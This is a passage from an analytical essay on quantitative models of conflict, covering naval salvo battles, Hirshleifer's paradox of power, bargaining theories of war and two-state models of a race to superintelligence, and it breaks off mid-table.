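Armstrong concludes that striking first would have been worth more to the Americans than a third carrier. He subtracts American losses from Japanese losses, and by that measure two carriers that strike first do better than even four that exchange simultaneous strikes with the Japanese. The third carrier is worth more if the measure is the chance of disabling both Japanese carriers. With simultaneous strikes, three American carriers disable both 84 per cent of the time. Two that strike first almost never do, although they would be in an excellent position for a further attack.

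A fleet can make up for striking second by having more carriers, but it needs a large advantage. If the Americans strike second with three carriers against two, both sides lose about half their force. With four against two, the Americans win clearly. A single carrier gains almost nothing from striking first against two, because it has too few aircraft to stop them from hitting back.

### When chance softens the result

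In the salvo model without chance, the order of fire stops mattering at exact thresholds. The order makes no difference if one side's missiles cannot get through. A side strong enough to destroy its enemy even with what survives a first strike does equal damage whether it fires second or simultaneously. Armstrong found that when chance is included, the effect of firing order changes gradually instead of stopping at these thresholds. A weak fleet always has some chance of getting a missile through, so even a greatly superior fleet should prefer to fire first. Luck can also let a fleet that fires second do better than one that fires first.

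In one of his simulations, four ships fire first at six of the same type. Each ship has four missiles and two attempts at interception, all with a two-in-three chance of success, and three hits disable a ship. The smaller fleet loses 2.6 ships on average, compared with about 2.8 when the calculation leaves out chance, but it loses all four in one battle out of eight and escapes unharmed in fewer than one in a hundred.

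Average losses are therefore a poor guide to the odds. Armstrong had already warned in 2005 that they can be highly misleading. He also argued that a navy's attitude to risk should depend on whether it expects to be the stronger or the weaker side. A fleet that would lose an average battle has good reason to prefer tactics that make the result less predictable.

### How much better at finding?

When attack is much stronger than defence, the side that fires first nearly always wins, so a side's chance of victory is roughly its chance of finding the enemy first. A small edge in detection or speed can then matter more than a large edge in numbers. The advantage of firing first also gives each side a reason to start a war before the other does.

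But the value of a small edge in detection depends on how detection works. Suppose both fleets search an empty ocean, and each has a constant chance per hour of finding the other. A fleet that searches 10 per cent faster finds the enemy first only 52 per cent of the time, and one that searches twice as fast does so 67 per cent of the time. Chance therefore still decides which fleet benefits from the one-sided battle that a salvo produces. These odds follow the raffle formula again, with search effort as the input and m = 1.

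Suppose two fleets sail straight at each other, one with radar that reaches 110 kilometres and the other with radar that reaches 100. If nothing goes wrong, the fleet with the longer range sees the other first every time. For search range, the curve is a step, and the 10 per cent edge is decisive.

The lead in detection must also be long enough for a strike to arrive. If the fleets close at 60 kilometres an hour, the longer-ranged radar gives a lead of ten minutes. A missile that flies at 900 kilometres an hour takes about seven minutes to arrive, which leaves three to identify the target and fire. Carrier aircraft took far longer. If each fleet needs four hours on average to find the other by chance, and an air strike takes two hours to launch and arrive, the fleet that is found first has a 39 per cent chance of finding its enemy and launching before the strike arrives. About two battles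 in five would then be exchanges of strikes, as at Coral Sea.

Armstrong lists other ways to get the first shot: strategic surprise at Pearl Harbor, better scouting at Midway, position in the Philippine Sea in 1944 and longer-ranged weapons at Latakia in 1973.

### What removes the premium

The first strike also failed in the battle of the Philippine Sea, where American fighters shot down most of the Japanese attackers and the American carriers stayed in action. Hughes found that by then the old rule of one carrier per air strike no longer worked without an explicit term for defence.

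Armstrong and Powell tested the same changes on the Coral Sea battle. With two thirds of their aircraft as fighters, the Americans lose about one carrier instead of 1.8, but they also do less than half as much damage. With fighters twice as effective, they lose 1.3. Each change alone leaves the defence overwhelmed, but combining both with a third carrier lets it stop nearly the whole attack and cuts American losses to between zero and 0.11 carriers. If the Americans had changed only the number of carriers, they would have needed four for a 95 per cent chance of disabling both Japanese carriers, and between 11 and 21 for a 95 per cent chance of losing none of their own.

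Reported interception rates can obscure this threshold. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night, and the Israeli military said that it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of them. Hughes's equations express defence as the number of missiles it can stop, not as a percentage. If a defence can stop 300, an attack of 300 does no damage, one of 330 scores 30 hits and one of 600 scores 300. A rate of 99 per cent against one salvo is therefore a poor guide to the result against a larger one. Timing matters for the same reason. The 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones that Iran launched in the 2026 campaign average about 170 a day over 39 days. A defence that could stop 170 at once would stop all of them at that pace, but less than 3 per cent if they arrived together.

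Real defences also miss some missiles before they are saturated, so the threshold is less sharp than in the equations.

Dispersal limits losses even when defence is weak. If the American carriers at Coral Sea had sailed far enough apart for the Japanese to find only one, the Americans would have lost about one carrier on average. However, the carrier the Japanese found would almost certainly have been lost, because it would no longer have shared the other's fighters. At Midway the *Yorktown* was sailing apart from the other two American carriers, which the Japanese never found.

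In the example with three ships on each side, suppose the fleet that fires first can find only one enemy ship. The fleet's 12 missiles score ten hits on that ship, when two would be enough to disable it. If the two hidden ships know where to aim, they fire back eight missiles, of which two get through and disable a ship. Each side then has two ships left, whereas the first strike would have won the battle outright if the fleet had found all three enemy ships.

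Hidden reserves can also be on land. Armstrong's *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* describes a model by Mahon, a Naval Postgraduate School student, in which a fleet fights truck-mounted missile launchers on shore. The trucks have little staying power, cannot shoot down missiles, and rely on partial concealment. A reserve that can still retaliate, as nuclear submarines can, removes much of the reward for striking first, even if the reserve could not win.

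AI could strengthen either the side that searches or the side that hides. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), whose RAND report also applied the square law to drones, include hiding versus finding among four military competitions that AI could reshape. They call their assessment preliminary and suggest that American forces may have to change important parts of how they operate to exploit AI's potential.

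Hughes's fuller equations show why modest changes on either side could matter. He multiplies striking power by a scouting factor between 0 and 1, which measures how well the attacker has located its targets. Decoys that draw missiles away before the defences engage them reduce striking power in the same way. In the three-ship example, if AI-controlled decoys attract a quarter of the 12 missiles, the damage falls from three ships to one and a half. If they attract half, the defences can stop the remaining six and the first strike does no damage. If AI helps the attacker recognise the decoys, all three ships are lost again.

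## Two states that divide their resources: the paradox of power

The models of land and sea battles take each side's force as given. But a state has to decide how many carriers to build, and workers who are building carriers can't build anything else. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer compares the choice to a race, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the opponent.

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) asked how two unequally rich sides would divide their resources. He observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, which is a paradox because we might expect the strong to grow stronger and the weak weaker. He argued that this happens because the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. His examples, quoted by Caruso in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*,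 include the Vietnam War and the nomadic tribes that preyed on richer cities and empires.

### Equal effort from unequal resources

Suppose that two sides own resources R_A and R_B. Each commits some of them to fighting, A and B, and uses the rest for production. In the simplest version, one unit of resources makes one unit of goods, so the joint product is

Y = R_A + R_B − A − B

Everything the two states produce goes into a common pool, which they divide by the ratio form, p = A^m / (A^m + B^m). Here p is a share of income rather than a chance of winning, because Hirshleifer had in mind a lasting situation between full war and full peace.

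If side A moves one more unit into fighting, its share rises by m × p × (1 − p) / A, which brings in that fraction of Y. The pool also shrinks by one unit, of which A would have received p. At A's best choice, the gain and the loss are equal, and the same holds for B:

A = m(1 − p)Y

B = mpY

Dividing the first equation by the second gives A/B = (1 − p)/p, which under the ratio form equals (B/A)^m. If A were larger than B, A/B would be above 1 and (B/A)^m below 1. They are equal only if A = B, so both sides put equal effort into fighting and each takes half the pool, however unequal their resources.

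With resources of 60 against 40 and m = 1, each side commits 25 units to fighting. The richer side produces 35 units and the poorer produces 15, but because their fighting efforts are equal, each receives half of the combined output, or 25 units. Fighting harder would leave the richer side with less. If it doubled its effort to 50, it would receive two thirds of the output, but the total would fall to 25 units and its share would be only 16.7.

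In general, each side commits a fraction m/(2 + 2m) of the two sides' combined resources. The poorer side must own at least that much, so the result holds as long as the richer side has no more than (2 + m)/m times the poorer side's resources. The limit is 3 to 1 at m = 1, 2 to 1 at m = 2 and 1.2 to 1 at m = 10. Within this limit, the richer side gets no larger share of the pool than the poorer side.

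### Ninety against ten

Beyond the limit, the poorer side commits everything it has and still wishes it could commit more. Suppose the resources are 90 against 10 and m is 1. The poorer side commits all 10 units. The richer side's best choice then satisfies

A = 10 × (90 − A) / (A + 10)

which gives A = 21.6. The richer side takes 68 per cent of a pool of 68.4 units, or 46.8, and the poorer side gets 21.6. If both had committed everything, the richer side would have had 90 per cent of the fighting strength, but there would have been nothing left to divide.

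Caruso distinguishes a strong form of the paradox, in which the two sides' incomes are equal, from a weak form, in which their incomes are unequal but less so than their resources were. A split of 90 to 10 is an example of the weak form, because a ratio of 9 to 1 in resources becomes about 2.2 to 1 in income. Beyond the limit, when m = 1, the poorer side's share of the income is the square root of its share of the combined resources. The richer side therefore needs 99 times its rival's resources to take 90 per cent of the income.

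The table shows the richer side's share of the pool when both sides choose their best effort.

| Decisiveness parameter | Limit for equal shares | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 3 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| m = 2 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| m = 10 | 1.2 to 1 | 50% | 85% | 98% |

A side with twice its rival's resources owns 67 per cent of the total, so at m = 10 it improves its relative position. Hirshleifer concluded that the richer side gains in this sense only when conflict is decisive enough. Under the equations for additive production, the richer side's share of income is always smaller than its share of resources if m is below 3. To gain relatively, it needs an m of about 3 if its resources are ten times its rival's, about 4.3 if they are twice its rival's and about 22 if they are 10 per cent greater.

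When m is higher, both sides put more into fighting and the pool shrinks, so the richer side can win a larger share and still end up with less. With resources of 67 against 33, its share rises from 50 per cent at m = 1 to 85 per cent at m = 10, but the amount it ends up with falls from 25 units to 23.

### When the richer side does better

The equal incomes depend on the assumption that all output can be captured. Suppose each side can instead protect half of its output. With resources of 75 against 25 and m = 1, both sides still put the same amount into fighting, 12.5 units each, and still divide the contested goods evenly, but the richer side ends up with 50 units and the poorer with 25.

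Trade also helps the richer side. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022), an online reconstruction of the model, describes Hirshleifer's more general production function, in which each side's work can make the other's more valuable. In one version, the joint product is (√E + √G)², where E and G are the two sides' productive efforts. A side that produces little then loses a lot by producing even less, so it puts less into fighting. When the richer side has 75 units and the poorer has 25, the poorer commits 17 to fighting instead of all 25, while the richer commits 27 and takes 61 per cent of the joint product.

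The less productive side fights harder because it gives up fewer goods for each unit it commits to fighting. Suppose a side with 60 units of resources faces one with 40, and each of the smaller side's units makes four times as many goods. At m = 1, the larger side commits twice as much to fighting and takes two thirds of the pool, more than its 60% share of the resources. Measured by what each side could produce, however, the larger side is the poorer one, with 60 against 160, and by that measure the paradox still holds. Caruso reports the same pattern in other models. In one by Skaperdas, the more powerful side gives up less production when it arms. In Herschel Grossman's model of insurrection, peasants spend more time rebelling when the ruler raises taxes, because they keep less of what they farm.

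So far, the two sides have fought over what they produce. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, considers a prize of fixed value that lies outside both countries, such as a disputed oilfield. Each side now keeps whatever it doesn't spend, and p is the chance of winning the prize. If both sides fight equally well and m is 1, each spends a quarter of the prize's value, as in Hirshleifer's 1989 example. A side's wealth makes no difference as long as it has at least that much to spend.

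How much the richer side's wealth helps then depends on how much is at stake. Take resources of 90 against 10 again:

| Value of the prize | Richer side commits | Poorer side commits | Richer side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 21.6 | 10 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

When the prize is large enough, both sides commit everything, and the odds equal the ratio of their resources. The paradox therefore disappears in a war that the richer side sees as a matter of survival. It is strongest when the stakes are modest compared with what the two sides own, because even a poor country then has enough resources to match its rival's effort.

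In Hirshleifer's additive model, the richer side gains nothing by moving first. A side that commits its effort before its rival responds can do no better than the effort it would have chosen anyway. Moving first can matter when the prize is fixed and one side has better weapons. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units of effort and one side's weapons are twice as effective. If both sides choose at the same time, each commits 22 units and the better-armed side wins 67 per cent of the time. If the better-armed side can commit first, it does best to commit 50. The rival's first unit would then add only one unit to its expected winnings, and each further unit would add less, so the rival commits nothing.

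All these results rely on the ratio form, since Hirshleifer's difference form also allows peace or submission.

### Tests in the laboratory

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 people. The subjects divided their resources between a joint investment and an effort to capture its proceeds. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others had a randomly chosen partner each round. The experiments also used two levels of decisiveness.

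At m = 1, within the limit, the model predicts that the two sides in such a game will put half of their combined resources into fighting. If they cooperated fully, they would put in nothing and both could be better off. The observed choices were overwhelmingly closer to the model's prediction than to cooperation, but players typically put somewhat less into fighting than predicted. The gap was larger among fixed partners, and larger in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. When one partner departed from the prediction, the other tended to depart in the same direction. Durham and colleagues consider this consistent with partners learning to cooperate.

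Clarke and Sopher (2017) report in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* that greater decisiveness increased conflict in these experiments, and they count this as support for the paradox of power. The result supports the model, which predicts that fighting will absorb half of all resources at m = 1 and two thirds at m = 2. But the paradox is about which side gains relative to the other, and both sides could fight more whether or not the paradox holds.

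Other experiments found more effort than theory predicts. Clarke and Sopher cite a review by Roman Sheremeta of thirty contest experiments, in which subjects consistently overinvested, sometimes so heavily that even the winners lost money. In their own experiment, some pairs started with five units each and others with seven against three. The subjects put more into defence than the theory predicted, although they also settled more often. Repeated meetings with the same partner may partly explain the contrast with the results of Durham and colleagues. Since actual effort can be higher or lower than predicted, figures like the 21.6 units above are at best a rough guide to how much a richer side will commit.

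*Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2017) tests decisiveness more directly. Its subjects had unequal access to productive resources and met repeatedly. In the noisy game, relative spending on conflict determined each player's chance of winning, while in the decisive game whoever spent more won. According to Clarke and Sopher, the decisive rule increased inequality between the players and the noisy rule reduced it.

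We would expect this from the model. Under the decisive rule, m is infinite and the limit (2 + m)/m falls to 1, so the richer side can always commit more than its rival. With 60 units against 40, it only has to commit slightly more than 40 to secure the whole pool, though the pool then contains fewer than 20 units.

In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, the same four economists (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues) studied what happens after a fight. They found that when players meet only once, letting the loser destroy resources can reduce the effort put into appropriation and leave more for everyone. The threat of destruction makes the resources less attractive to fight for.

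These subjects played for small stakes. As Clarke and Sopher note, people tend to be roughly indifferent to risk when little money is involved, and the models assume the same indifference. A government that could lose its country may well worry more about even a small chance of defeat and spend more to avoid it.

### Resources owned and resources committed

A force ratio can therefore compare either the resources two sides own or the resources they commit to the fight. The contest success function needs the ratio of resources committed, but comparisons of population, income or total armed forces usually measure resources owned. In the additive model at m = 1, a side that owns 10 times as much as its rival commits only 2.3 times as much to the fighting. It would have to own 120 times as much to commit 10 times as much.

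Anyone who confuses the resources a side owns with those it commits to fighting will misjudge how decisive a conflict is. Suppose that fighting works like a raffle, with m equal to 1, but a researcher records only what each side owned. Up to a ratio of 3 to 1, the researcher would conclude that strength has no effect. At 10 to 1, the richer side would take 70 per cent, and the researcher would estimate m at about 0.36. The battle records mostly avoid this error because they count the men present.

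The paradox of power is that the poorer side does better than its resources suggest, though it may still lose. This distinction also matters for claims about entire wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft notes that a disparity of 1.1 to 1 would literally make a conflict asymmetric, but he set the threshold at 10 to 1, before adjusting the measure, to sharpen the puzzle of why weak sides win. His review of asymmetric wars since 1800 supports the expectation that the strong side wins. That is consistent with Hirshleifer's model, which also favours the richer side at that ratio.

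The United States has five times as much computing power as China. If that ratio measures the strength each side commits to the contest, the United States has an 83 per cent chance of winning in a raffle. If it measures the resources each side owns, the United States gets only 59 per cent of the pool in Hirshleifer's model. Neither number is a forecast. Hirshleifer's model allows for a follower that concentrates its resources on the contest while the leader uses most of its own for something else.

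Each side's resources can also change as the conflict continues. *Continuing Conflict* extends the model to two groups that fight over renewable natural resources for many periods, and concludes that the paradox of power is "self-correcting". As a poor group keeps gaining on its rival, the gap in wealth between them narrows, and the poor group has less reason to specialise in fighting.

The richer side can change its effort much faster than its wealth. In the fixed-prize example, it committed only 21.6 of its 90 units when the prize was worth 100. If its rival's success convinces it that the prize is worth 1,000, it can more than quadruple its effort, while the poorer side has already committed everything it has.

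## Bargaining when both sides know who would win

In Hirshleifer's model with m = 1, the two sides often use half their resources for fighting and then divide the rest equally. If they could foresee that result, both would be better off agreeing to an equal split in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, says the central puzzle about war is why states don't settle beforehand, when both lose something by fighting whoever wins.

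Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. Both know that A would win a war with probability p and take everything, and that the war would cost them c_A and c_B. On average, fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer a peaceful division if

p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

With p at 0.9 and costs of 0.05 each, any division that gives A between 0.85 and 0.95 leaves both sides better off than a war. The width of this range always equals the sum of the two costs.

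The contest success function matters even if nobody fights, because it determines p. The table shows the shares of the territory that the stronger side could get without a war, if a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05.

| Decisiveness parameter | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 47–57% | 62–72% | 86–96% |
| m = 2 | 50–60% | 75–85% | 94–100% |
| m = 10 | 67–77% | 95–100% | 95–100% |

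B has to give something up only if A's present share is below this range. If p is 0.9 and A already holds 87 per cent, war would leave A worse off, so B can ignore its threats. If A holds half, B must hand over at least another 35 per cent to avoid war, and is better off doing so than fighting. The split within the range depends on who can make a final offer. If A can, it will ask for almost 95 per cent.

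A can even demand everything once B's chance of winning is worth less to B than the cost of fighting. If war costs B 0.05, A needs a 95 per cent chance of winning, which takes a force ratio of 19 to 1 at m = 1 but only 1.34 to 1 at m = 10. If war costs B 0.3, A needs only a 70 per cent chance, which takes a ratio of 2.3 to 1 at m = 1. A decisive strategic advantage could therefore depend as much on how badly the weaker side would suffer in a war as on the leader's strength.

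### Disagreement about the odds

No division satisfies both sides if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 by more than the combined cost of the war, measured as a share of what is at stake. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked immediately. Those estimates add up to about 1.5, so a peaceful division could satisfy both only if the war would cost them together at least about half of what was at stake.

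Japan had better intelligence about both armies and repeatedly offered to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should agree on the odds, so they can disagree only if one side has information it keeps secret or cannot credibly share. He concedes that he knows of no clear case in which a rival's firmness in a crisis led leaders to conclude that they were less likely to win. That suggests to me that plain misjudgement plays a larger part than his theory allows.

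War can also break out when both sides agree on p but A does not know B's cost of fighting. Suppose A's own cost is 0.05 and it thinks B's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. A could demand p, which B would always accept, but on average A does best by demanding p + 0.075 and accepting a 37.5 per cent risk of war. This risk is the same at every p up to 0.925, then falls because A has less than 0.075 left to demand.

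Asking B about its costs doesn't help, because B would say they were low even if they were high. In July 1914, German leaders expected "blustering" from St Petersburg and gave little weight to Russian warnings. To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and this may itself make war more likely. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

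Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that secret information cannot fully explain war. If it did, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always rather concede than fight. But Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims during 1939 and went to war anyway. Secrecy also explains long civil wars poorly, since fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

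### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem to allow no compromise. Fearon accepts this as a possible cause of war but doubts that it matters often, because states can add money or other concessions to a deal. They could also draw lots, as Mafia dons apparently did to allocate construction contracts among families.

Powell argues that war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and one that destroys part of the prize. If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning and fighting destroys a tenth of the prize's value, war is worth 0.81 to A and 0.09 to B. A peaceful draw with the same odds is worth 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, so both should prefer it. But the loser of the draw can still refuse to hand over the prize and fight for it. Powell concludes that the real obstacle to a peaceful settlement is that nobody can enforce a promise to accept the result.

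### When a rival is growing stronger

Unenforceable promises cause the most trouble when the balance of power is changing. A preventive war is one that a declining state starts to avoid worse terms later. Both states would prefer a guarantee that the rising one will not exploit its future strength, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the guarantee would be worthless after power shifted.

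In an example with two equal periods, each period has a prize of 1. Whoever wins a war in the first period gets both prizes, and the war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. The rival now has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the declining side attacks immediately, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3.

If the declining side waits, it can receive at most the whole prize, 1, in the first period. In the second period, the stronger rival needs to offer it only what it would get by fighting. If the rival's chance of winning has risen to 50 per cent, this is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. The total is 1.4, so the declining side waits. If the rival's chance will rise to 70 per cent, the second period brings only 0.2 and the total is 1.2, so the declining side attacks now.

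Both sides could do better than war even in the second case. If the declining side received 1 now and 0.35 later, it would have 1.35 and the rival 0.65, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from a war. But the rival can't commit to giving 0.35 later, when it will be strong enough to give only 0.2.

In this example, the declining side attacks if its rival's chance of winning will more than double. This condition does not depend on the cost of war, because a side that waits avoids that cost but loses the same amount to its rival's demands in the second period. The result assumes that the rival sets the terms in that period. If the declining side could make the final offer instead, it would attack only if the rival's chance rose above 80 per cent. Powell's more general condition also compares the shift in power with the amount that both sides save by not fighting.

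A longer future makes small shifts more dangerous, because the first period's prize is then a smaller part of the total and gives the declining side less reason to wait. With ten periods instead of two, the declining side attacks if the rival's chance of winning will rise from 30 per cent to more than 33 per cent. If the two sides start out equal, the threshold is 56 per cent. At m = 1, a 10 per cent edge would raise the rival's chance to only 52 per cent, too little to provoke an attack, but a two-to-one edge would raise it to 67 per cent and provoke one. At m = 10, a 10 per cent edge would be enough, since it gives the rival a 72 per cent chance.

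States don't attack at every such shift. Germany's fear of growing Russian power made its leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone produced the war. A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

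Powell finds the same mechanism when the advantage of striking first is so large, as in the carrier battles, that there is no bargain both sides can trust. He also finds it when the disputed territory is itself a source of military power.

### Denmark and Finland

German troops invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940, and the Danish government gave up within hours. It had almost no chance of winning, and fighting on would have cost many lives. Germany let the king, the government and the parliament remain in place. This arrangement lasted until August 1943, when the government refused new German demands and the occupiers imposed martial law. Denmark made its concession after the invasion had begun, so this is an imperfect example of a bargain that replaced a war.

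In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, among other territory, apparently to protect Leningrad, and Finland refused. Fearon says the Finns were reluctant mainly because they feared Stalin would use these gains to press for more. He also suggests that a small state may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue.

The Soviet Union attacked that November, and by March 1940 Finland had to give up about a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had originally asked for, but it remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. The Finns' distrust therefore seems well founded, though we can't tell from this comparison whether their refusal saved them.

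### Bargaining in the laboratory

An experiment with 144 students at the University of Virginia tested how unequal power affects bargaining. One player demanded part of $10, and the other could accept or make a counteroffer from a reduced sum of $9. If the first player refused the counteroffer, the roll of a ten-sided die decided who got the $9, and each player paid $2 for the conflict. Both players knew the first player's chance of winning, which was 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent.

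With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the first player could expect $5.20 from fighting (0.8 × 9 − 2) and should therefore accept a counteroffer of $6. That would leave the second player $3, so the first player could safely demand $7 at the start. The same reasoning gives opening demands of $5, $3 and $1 for the other three chances, and implies that there should be no conflict.

The students' demands rose with their chance of winning, but less steeply than predicted, and weak players in particular asked for too much. About a quarter of the games ended in conflict, whether the players' chances were close or far apart. Mistakes may explain much of this. If people sometimes refuse a good offer, the second player has reason to make generous counteroffers, and a weak first player loses less by asking for too much. A model with one parameter for such errors predicts roughly the observed amount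 of conflict.

Power may matter more in other settings. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) found that more unequal pairs fought more often when the players chose their own demands, but that conflict did not depend on the balance of power when they responded to a mediator's proposal. In Clarke and Sopher's experiment, many subjects compromised even when fighting would have paid them more, partly because they disliked risk and partly out of generosity. Clarke and Sopher also cite an experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta in which side payments reduced conflict even when the agreement was not binding. Purely selfish players would have ignored such agreements, so these students may have had less of a commitment problem than governments do.

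### Sabotage as a deterrent

An expected decisive strategic advantage is an extreme case of shifting power, because the shift would be large, permanent and possibly fast. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

In the ten-period example, suppose that one of two equal powers will dominate completely from the second period on. The other can expect 5 minus the cost of war if it attacks now, and at most 1 if it waits, so it attacks unless war would cost it more than 4, or 40 per cent of everything at stake. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost that much, so a state in this position would look for a less destructive way to stop its rival.

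In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for example with cyberattacks. They compare it to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may arise by default. It describes an escalation ladder that begins with cyberattacks and model poisoning and may end with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

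The two-period example shows why the threat could be credible. Suppose that the declining side now receives 0.7 per period, in line with its strength, and that its rival's AI project will raise the rival's chance of winning from 30 to 70 per cent. Doing nothing gives the declining side 0.7 + 0.2, or 0.9, and war gives it 1.3. If it can reliably stop the project by sabotage, which reduces its total by 0.02, it keeps 0.7 in both periods and ends up with 1.38. A rival that expects the sabotage has no reason to start the project.

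But if the rival protects its project so well that sabotage succeeds less than 84 per cent of the time, war becomes the better option in the example, provided it would cost the declining side less than 0.7. Above that, the declining side would sooner let the rival overtake it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. They also point out that even ordinary sabotage risks military escalation, which the calculation leaves out, and they doubt that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently. Still, they count deterrence among the promising alternatives to racing.

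The threat also works only if each side can see what the other is doing. According to Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro trace the most dangerous power shifts to deliberate military investments, which the other side may fail to detect. In the example, a rival that expects its project to be discovered and attacked does better by not starting it, because it gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. If it can keep the project secret, it gets 1.1 from starting it.

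The declining side then has to act on suspicion. If war is its only option, it attacks once it thinks a secret project is more than 20 per cent likely. If it can use reliable sabotage at a loss of 0.02, the threshold falls to 4 per cent, and at that level 24 of every 25 acts of sabotage would hit a country with no secret project. Sabotage at such a small loss therefore makes war less attractive but can lead to many more attacks on countries that have no such project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests making AI development more visible, and reducing capabilities and infrastructure so that a country would need longer to break out.

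Outsiders can probably count data centres more easily than they can judge what the models inside them can do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) is an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security experts. It lists the amount of computing needed to reach key capabilities among the open questions that affect racing and pre-emption. It also notes that models can do many tasks only when they have enough computing power to reason at length, which makes their abilities harder to assess. None of the experts was confident they could predict how AI would change international security.

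The available measures of the American lead over China could support very different estimates of p. If American leaders applied the raffle formula to private investment and Chinese leaders applied it to the number of notable models, the Americans would put their own chance of winning at 92 per cent and the Chinese would put theirs at 27 per cent. These add up to 119 per cent, so no peaceful division would satisfy both sides unless they expected their combined losses from a war to exceed 19 per cent of the value of what was at stake.

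## Two-state models of a race to superintelligence

The raffle formula is only one possible source for p, and researchers who model an AI race choose others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, has two states competing to build superintelligence first. If both make the same choice about safety, the front-runner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the capability gap, which combines factors such as computing power, research progress and GDP, and σ is technological uncertainty. The formula is Hirshleifer's difference form with k = 1/σ. The preprint's diagrams use σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. With a gap of 0.1, the front-runner has a 73 per cent chance of winning when σ = 0.1 and a 62 per cent chance when σ = 0.2. As σ approaches zero, the front-runner's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent, however small its lead.

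The preprint does not define the unit of the gap, so 0.1 need not mean an edge of 10 per cent. One natural reading is that the gap is the natural logarithm of the force ratio. The formula then becomes the ratio form with m = 1/σ:

| Uncertainty (σ) | m | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 72% | over 99.9% | near certain |
| 0.2 | 5 | 62% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Both curves are steeper than the ones Hwang estimated from battles, but neither value of σ comes from data. In the formula, σ measures how easily luck can overturn a lead. The preprint also describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but the two states' chances always add up to one, so in the model one of them always succeeds.

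### When each state would pause

Each state either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system. That figure is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. In return, a state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the capability scale. With a gap of 0.1 and σ at 0.1, a front-runner that races alone wins 92 per cent of the time, and one that pauses while the laggard races wins only 38 per cent. (Even when both states "pause", one of them still builds a safe superintelligence in this model, so the word means something closer to slow and careful development.)

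A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C. If the front-runner pauses, the laggard also prefers to pause when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

where s is the safety level of a state that races, 0.85. With W = 1, a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2.8, so catastrophe has to be 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. Similar thresholds for the other choices divide the possibilities into four outcomes. In "preemption", both states race and nothing else is stable. In "trust", a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other. In "subversion", the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. In "safe harmony", both pause. The table gives the values of C that lead to each when W = 1.

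| Gap | σ | Front-runner's chance | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
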